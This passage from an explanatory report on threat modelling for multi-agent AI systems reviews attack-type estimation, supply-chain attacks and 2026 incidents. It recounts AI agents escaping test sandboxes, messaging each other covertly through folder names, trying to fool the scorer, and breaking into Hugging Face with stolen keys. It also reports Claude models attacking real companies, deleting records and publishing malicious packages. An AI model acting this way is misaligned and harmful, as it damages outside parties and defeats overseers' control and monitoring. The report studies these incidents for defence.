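But this limit applies only to inputs the fuzzer can generate. Böhme compares the problem to a net that can't catch animals smaller than its mesh. If each of the purchasing company's test attacks comes from a single supplier agent, running more of them won't reveal what six agents could do together.

### Why 3% may be the wrong figure

Good-Turing estimates require a random sample, and security testers rarely produce one. Paul and Nandy's experiment on financial agents used 50 attack texts for each of 14 chosen types. No type appeared exactly once, so the estimate would be 0% however many types they had left out. Generating many variations from a few templates also lowers the estimate, because it turns rare types into common ones. Testers who avoid repeating themselves raise the estimate, because most of their types appear only once.

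The result also depends on what counts as a type. The estimate is 100% if the company treats each of its 200 attack texts as a separate type, because every type then appears once, and 0% if it calls them all "prompt injection". The company should therefore define its types before collecting attacks and publish the definitions with the result.

Böhme requires the same input always to belong to the same species, but a coordinator that runs on a language model may obey an instruction in one test and ignore it in the next. This doesn't matter if testers classify attacks by their design. If they classify attacks by what the agents did, they have to treat the model's random choices as part of the input, and testing each attack text only once will miss rare responses. The estimate may then be too high or too low, depending on how often those responses would have repeated known types.

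Finally, the method assumes that each type's share of attacks stays roughly constant. Böhme found that the estimates still worked fairly well for a fuzzer that changes its behaviour as it learns, because the changes become smaller over time. A dishonest supplier has no reason to make smaller changes over time. If it finds an attack type missing from the company's tests, it can use that type on every order, even though the estimated chance of meeting a new type was only 3%.

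## What have recent incidents shown about these threat models?

Going through a real incident step by step and comparing each step with the threat model can show the purchasing company which threats are missing, whereas an estimate that four are missing gives only their number.

### Working backwards from an attack

The analyst splits the incident into events, looks for the listed threat that describes each event, and then looks for the defence that should have stopped it. The model can fall short in three ways, and each needs a different repair:

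- **Missing threat:** nothing on the list describes the event, so the list needs a new entry.
- **Listed threat without a working defence:** the analyst expected the event, but the defence was absent, failed or came too late.
- **False assumption:** the model ruled the event out because of something that wasn't true. The company has to recheck every other conclusion that relied on it.

*Closing the Chain* (Hamer, Hines and colleagues, 2025) worked backwards from three attacks on software supply chains, the outside code and tools that go into a program. In the SolarWinds attack, intruders inserted malicious code into a company's product as the company built it, and thousands of customers installed the result. Log4j, a widely used component, had an accidental flaw that many attackers exploited. In the XZ Utils attack, someone spent over two years becoming a trusted maintainer of a compression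 tool, then hid a backdoor in it.

The team extracted 529 attacker events from 106 reports and matched them to 114 techniques, only 12 of which appeared in all three attacks. They then linked the techniques to 73 protective tasks that ten security frameworks recommend. They used four methods to find candidate links, one of which used a language model, and kept the links that at least three methods supported.

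Suppose a framework contains $m$ tasks that help against an attack and $u$ that don't, and lacks $k$ tasks that would have helped. Hamer and colleagues calculate

$$\text{coverage} = \frac{m}{m+u}, \qquad \text{completeness} = \frac{m}{m+k}.$$

Coverage, which resembles precision, is the share of a framework's tasks that would have helped against an attack. Completeness, which resembles recall, is the share of all helpful tasks that the framework includes. For SolarWinds, 37 tasks would have helped. A NIST guide has 44 tasks, including 25 of those 37, so its coverage is 57% and its completeness is 68%. OpenSSF Scorecard has only nine tasks, six of them helpful, so its coverage is 67% but its completeness is 16%. A short list can therefore have high coverage while omitting most of the tasks a company needs.

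Three of the 37 tasks were missing from all ten frameworks: supporting open-source projects with money or staff, scanning development systems for suspicious behaviour, and arranging in advance to work with partners during an incident. Earlier researchers had recommended all three.

The XZ Utils attack is the most relevant of the three to an open system. Accounts that were probably fake spent months pressing the volunteer who ran the project to make the attacker a maintainer. Hamer and colleagues found no technique for this pressure in MITRE ATT&CK, the catalogue they used, so they added one. As with the six chair quotes, one party seems to have used several identities to influence a decision.

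The study covers only three famous attacks, and its links are judgements about which tasks should help. It didn't measure how well the tasks work.

### The intrusion at Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing its models' hacking ability on ExploitGym, a set of exercises in exploiting software flaws. The agents worked in test environments without direct internet access. According to OpenAI's technical report, agents escaped these environments and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Nobody had told them to do this. Many had been unable to solve their exercises honestly. No model had ever solved 198 of the 898 exercises, and 93% of the exercises that agents discussed with each other were among those 198.

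OpenAI says the agents were looking for solutions online. After six days at OpenAI, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) concluded in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* that the agents were mainly trying to learn how the automatic scorer worked so that they could fool it.

The table matches the main events to threats that existing lists already contain.

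| Event | Closest listed threat | Why it succeeded |
|---|---|---|
| Agents in separate tests left each other messages in a service that supplied software packages | Covert coordination | False assumption that separate tests couldn't communicate |
| Agents reached the internet through the same service | Elevation of privilege | False assumption that blocking direct access was enough |
| Agents used Hugging Face users' access keys, which they found online | Spoofing | No working defence: the keys were still valid |
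| Agents uploaded datasets that made Hugging Face's servers run commands | Elevation of privilege | No working defence: the processing software could run code hidden in a dataset |
| Agents used credentials from those servers to reach other systems | Borrowed authority | No working defence: the credentials opened too much |

Every event has a match in the lists, but that is weak evidence that the lists are good, because a category as broad as "elevation of privilege" will fit almost any break-in. *Cyber-Capable AI Agents* (2026) maps the same incident to its own categories and warns that such matches don't validate the categories.

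OpenAI probably left communication between agents out of its threat model. The only risks it names for its network controls are unauthorised traffic, prohibited destinations and poor visibility of what a model does online. Threats from communication between agents were already known, since Schroeder de Witt and colleagues had written about swarms and secret collusion in 2025.

More specific threat lists might have missed the incident too. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* notes that the incident involved no dormant backdoor, no hidden instruction that took over the attacking model and no self-replicating worm. A month earlier, *Signals in the Noise* (2026) had pointed out that ATT&CK did not cover an authorised system that pursues its goal further than its owners intended.

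The agents' position depends on whose threat model it is. For OpenAI, they began as authorised users of the package service and gained an infrastructure position when they took administrator control of it. For Hugging Face, they were outsiders who acted as users once they had the keys. Both companies can assign these positions without deciding whether the agents meant any harm.

### What detection saw, and when

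OpenAI's monitoring noticed the agents well before they reached Hugging Face.

| Date in 2026 | What someone noticed | Response |
|---|---|---|
| 27 June | An OpenAI alert showed scanning inside the research network | Staff traced it to ExploitGym and found the agents' message board, but let the test continue |
| 5 July | The package service had crashed, and agents had administrator control of it | OpenAI took it offline, rebuilt it and resumed testing on 7 July |
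| By 16 July | Hugging Face's monitoring connected several signs of an intrusion | Hugging Face removed the attacker and announced the attack, without knowing which model was behind it |
| 19 July | An OpenAI alert showed unusual requests from accounts linked to the package service | OpenAI stopped the test and found the link to Hugging Face the next day |

The first alert came two weeks before 11 July, when agents ran their first command on a Hugging Face server. OpenAI could have marked detection as present in a coverage matrix, but the detection didn't lead to isolation. The repair after 5 July closed only the routes that staff had found. By 8 July, agents had regained internet access through a different flaw in the same service and were exchanging messages through folder names instead of file contents.

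Hugging Face was slow to act as well. Its systems raised warnings, but escalation took too long, according to *I keep thinking about these 17,600 attempts* (Lorica, 2026), a commentary on recent attacks. Much of the intrusion happened over a weekend. According to Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), serious alerts now reach staff within minutes on any day of the week.

### Did the attack need many agents?

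Wijk and colleagues found that about 1,200 agents that were meant to be isolated from one another used the message board and sent over 70,000 messages and files. About 700 joined the attack on Hugging Face. One agent found working access keys, another reproduced a method for extracting data, and a third ran the first commands on the servers. Some agents risked failing their own exercises to run experiments whose results would help the others.

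Wijk and colleagues judge that the group reached milestones that a single agent of similar ability probably couldn't have reached. They didn't compare the group with agents that had no message board, so nobody has measured how much interaction contributed. Some early steps didn't need a group, because two agents independently took control of the machines that hosted their sandboxes.

The message board was like an open system in that any agent that found it could join under a name of its choice, and membership grew for days. But OpenAI ran all the agents, so the case provides little evidence about agents whose owners compete. It does suggest that a group can recruit newcomers easily, since over 90% of the 533 agents active on the board during the main attack quickly joined in. If a hostile outsider had been able to post there, it might have recruited them just as easily.

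### Four tests that were not simulations

OpenAI's disclosure on 21 July prompted Anthropic to check its own tests. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes the first three cases it found, and its September report, *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents*, adds a fourth. In all four, a partner company had built a hacking exercise with a fictional target. The instructions told the Claude model that it had no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left the connection open.

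- **Claude Opus 4.7** attacked a real company that had the same name as the fictional target, downloaded user data and deleted records.
- **Claude Mythos 5** published a malicious package in a public software registry. Fifteen real systems ran it within about an hour, and the model used credentials from one of them to enter a security company's database.
- **An internal research model** broke into unrelated systems and stopped when it realised they were real.
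- **An early version of Claude Opus 4.6** broke into outside systems after it had been unable to abort its exercise.

In each incident, everyone involved, including Anthropic and its partner, wrongly believed that the network was closed. A connection test before each exercise would have shown that it was not. The model was an authorised user within the exercise but an outsider to the companies it attacked.

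Nobody detected these incidents while they were happening. Anthropic began its review on 23 July and identified the first three the next day, but the earliest dated from April. Anthropic could at first reach only two of the affected companies, and neither had noticed anything. The review covered about 141,000 test runs but missed some that also had internet access, including the January run in which the fourth incident occurred. A later search of about 481 million transcripts found nothing else as serious.

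Each run in these incidents had a single copy of the model, so no agents interacted. The incidents are evidence about a weakness that any agent could bring into a multi-agent system, but not about what agents might do together.

### When the first explanation is wrong

In July, Anthropic attributed the incidents mainly to the open connection and to the models' belief that everything was simulated. By September it had changed its mind. Its researchers restarted the Mythos 5 run from various points and altered the evidence in front of the model. Clearer signs that the network was real made the model more likely to mention possible harm but hardly changed what it did, and it stopped only when the proof was unambiguous. Anthropic concluded that the models had interpreted evidence in ways that favoured continuing, and had been reckless.

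Anthropic had seen milder forms of both tendencies before, so the threat was already on its list, but its pre-release tests had never included an exercise with mixed signs about whether it was real and no permitted solution. Closing the connection wouldn't always be enough, either. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes a separate incident in which Mythos 5 took unauthorised actions on the internet during a test by the UK AI Security Institute, which had deliberately given it access.

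Both companies checked whether newer defences would have caught their incidents. OpenAI says that its current monitoring, which reads models' reasoning, would have alerted staff more than a day before the break-in at Hugging Face. Anthropic found that a similar monitor would have missed the Mythos 5 incident because it also accepted the model's argument that everything was simulated. Anthropic's newer live monitors, which can block an action, did catch the behaviour. Replaying an incident can show that a defence fails, but catching a known incident is weaker evidence that the defence will catch the next one.

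Outside analysts can also test an incident's reported cause. *Replication of Agentic Security Events* (Wang, Alam and colleagues, 2026) rebuilds incidents offline and pairs each with a control that differs only in that cause. In July 2025, for example, Replit's coding agent deleted a customer's live database. In the replication, software tests use the live database, while in the control they use a temporary one. Current models deleted live records in about half of the replication sessions and in none of the 15 control sessions. Across all the replications, five models repeated the reported mistake in 18% to 33% of runs, compared with at most 1% in the controls.

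The purchasing company could do the same for the unwanted assembly service by replaying the order with and without the supplier's false claim of approval in the shared memory.

### When to revise the model

These cases suggest specific events that should make a company reopen its threat model.

| Trigger | Evidence | What the purchasing company should recheck |
|---|---|---|
| Agents get a new tool or shared service | Agents turned a package service into a message board | Which agents can now leave data for others, and what the service can reach |
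| The rules for joining or gaining a role change | Probable fake accounts helped an attacker become a maintainer of XZ Utils | How many identities one owner can have, and how many votes they carry |
| The company adopts a more capable or persistent model | An unusually persistent research model drove most of the Hugging Face attack | Every defence that relies on an attacker giving up |
| An outside partner sets up part of the system | Anthropic and its partner had misunderstood each other about internet access | Each assumption that one side thinks the other has checked |
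| An assumption fails, even without harm | Agents took over the package service before they reached Hugging Face | Every row in the coverage matrix that relies on the assumption |
| An alert fits no listed threat | Staff saw the message board on 27 June and let the test continue | Whether the list needs a new row before work resumes |
| Another organisation reports an incident | OpenAI's disclosure led Anthropic to its own cases | Whether the same steps would work in the purchasing service |

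A trigger needs an immediate response as well as a later review. On 27 June, the test continued because nobody saw a need to stop it. OpenAI now aims to notify staff within 30 minutes of detecting worrying activity. For the most serious alerts, staff are expected to pause the activity unless they can establish within another 30 minutes that it was a false alarm.

A service with many false alarms would often interrupt legitimate work if it stopped everything at each alert. The purchasing company could pause only payments while it investigates and let suppliers keep sending quotes.

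### Why reported incidents are a biased sample

Public records include only the incidents that somebody noticed. Suppose the purchasing company suffers 20 accidental deletions and 20 cases of price-fixing. It notices and reports ten of the deletions but only one case of price-fixing, because rigged quotes look normal. Anyone who relied on its reports would think deletions were ten times as common as price-fixing.

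Organisations may also keep quiet about what they notice. *AI Security Priorities* (2026) lists liability, competition law and contracts among the barriers to sharing such information. Near misses are especially likely to go unreported because definitions differ on whether an event without actual harm counts as an incident (*Open Problems in AI Incident Governance*, 2026). If the agents had stopped after taking over OpenAI's package service, the public might never have heard about it.

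The 2026 cases also come from an unusual setting, in which the companies were testing hacking ability and had deliberately switched off some safeguards. OpenAI found in early experiments that the instructions and software it uses in its coding product could cut attacks on outside infrastructure to less than 1% of their rate in the tests. A purchasing agent would probably behave differently from one whose task is to break into a computer.

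Published accounts also contain mistakes. Of 253 incident records that Wang, Alam and colleagues checked, 76 needed correction, and sources contradicted another two. Even accurate accounts may omit details needed for multi-agent analysis. *Beyond Predictable Paths* (2026) recommends that incident reports record what agents read from and wrote to memory, how they delegated tasks, which trust boundaries they crossed and how they communicated.

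Of the 72 incidents with real-world harm that Wang, Alam and colleagues studied, 62 (86%) had no attacker. The purchasing company's threat model therefore needs to include agents that cause harm without an attacker behind them. The share of the company's own losses that are accidental may differ from 86%, because a coding agent that deletes a database is hard to overlook, while a firm that wins an order with six coordinated quotes has a strong reason to hide the scheme.
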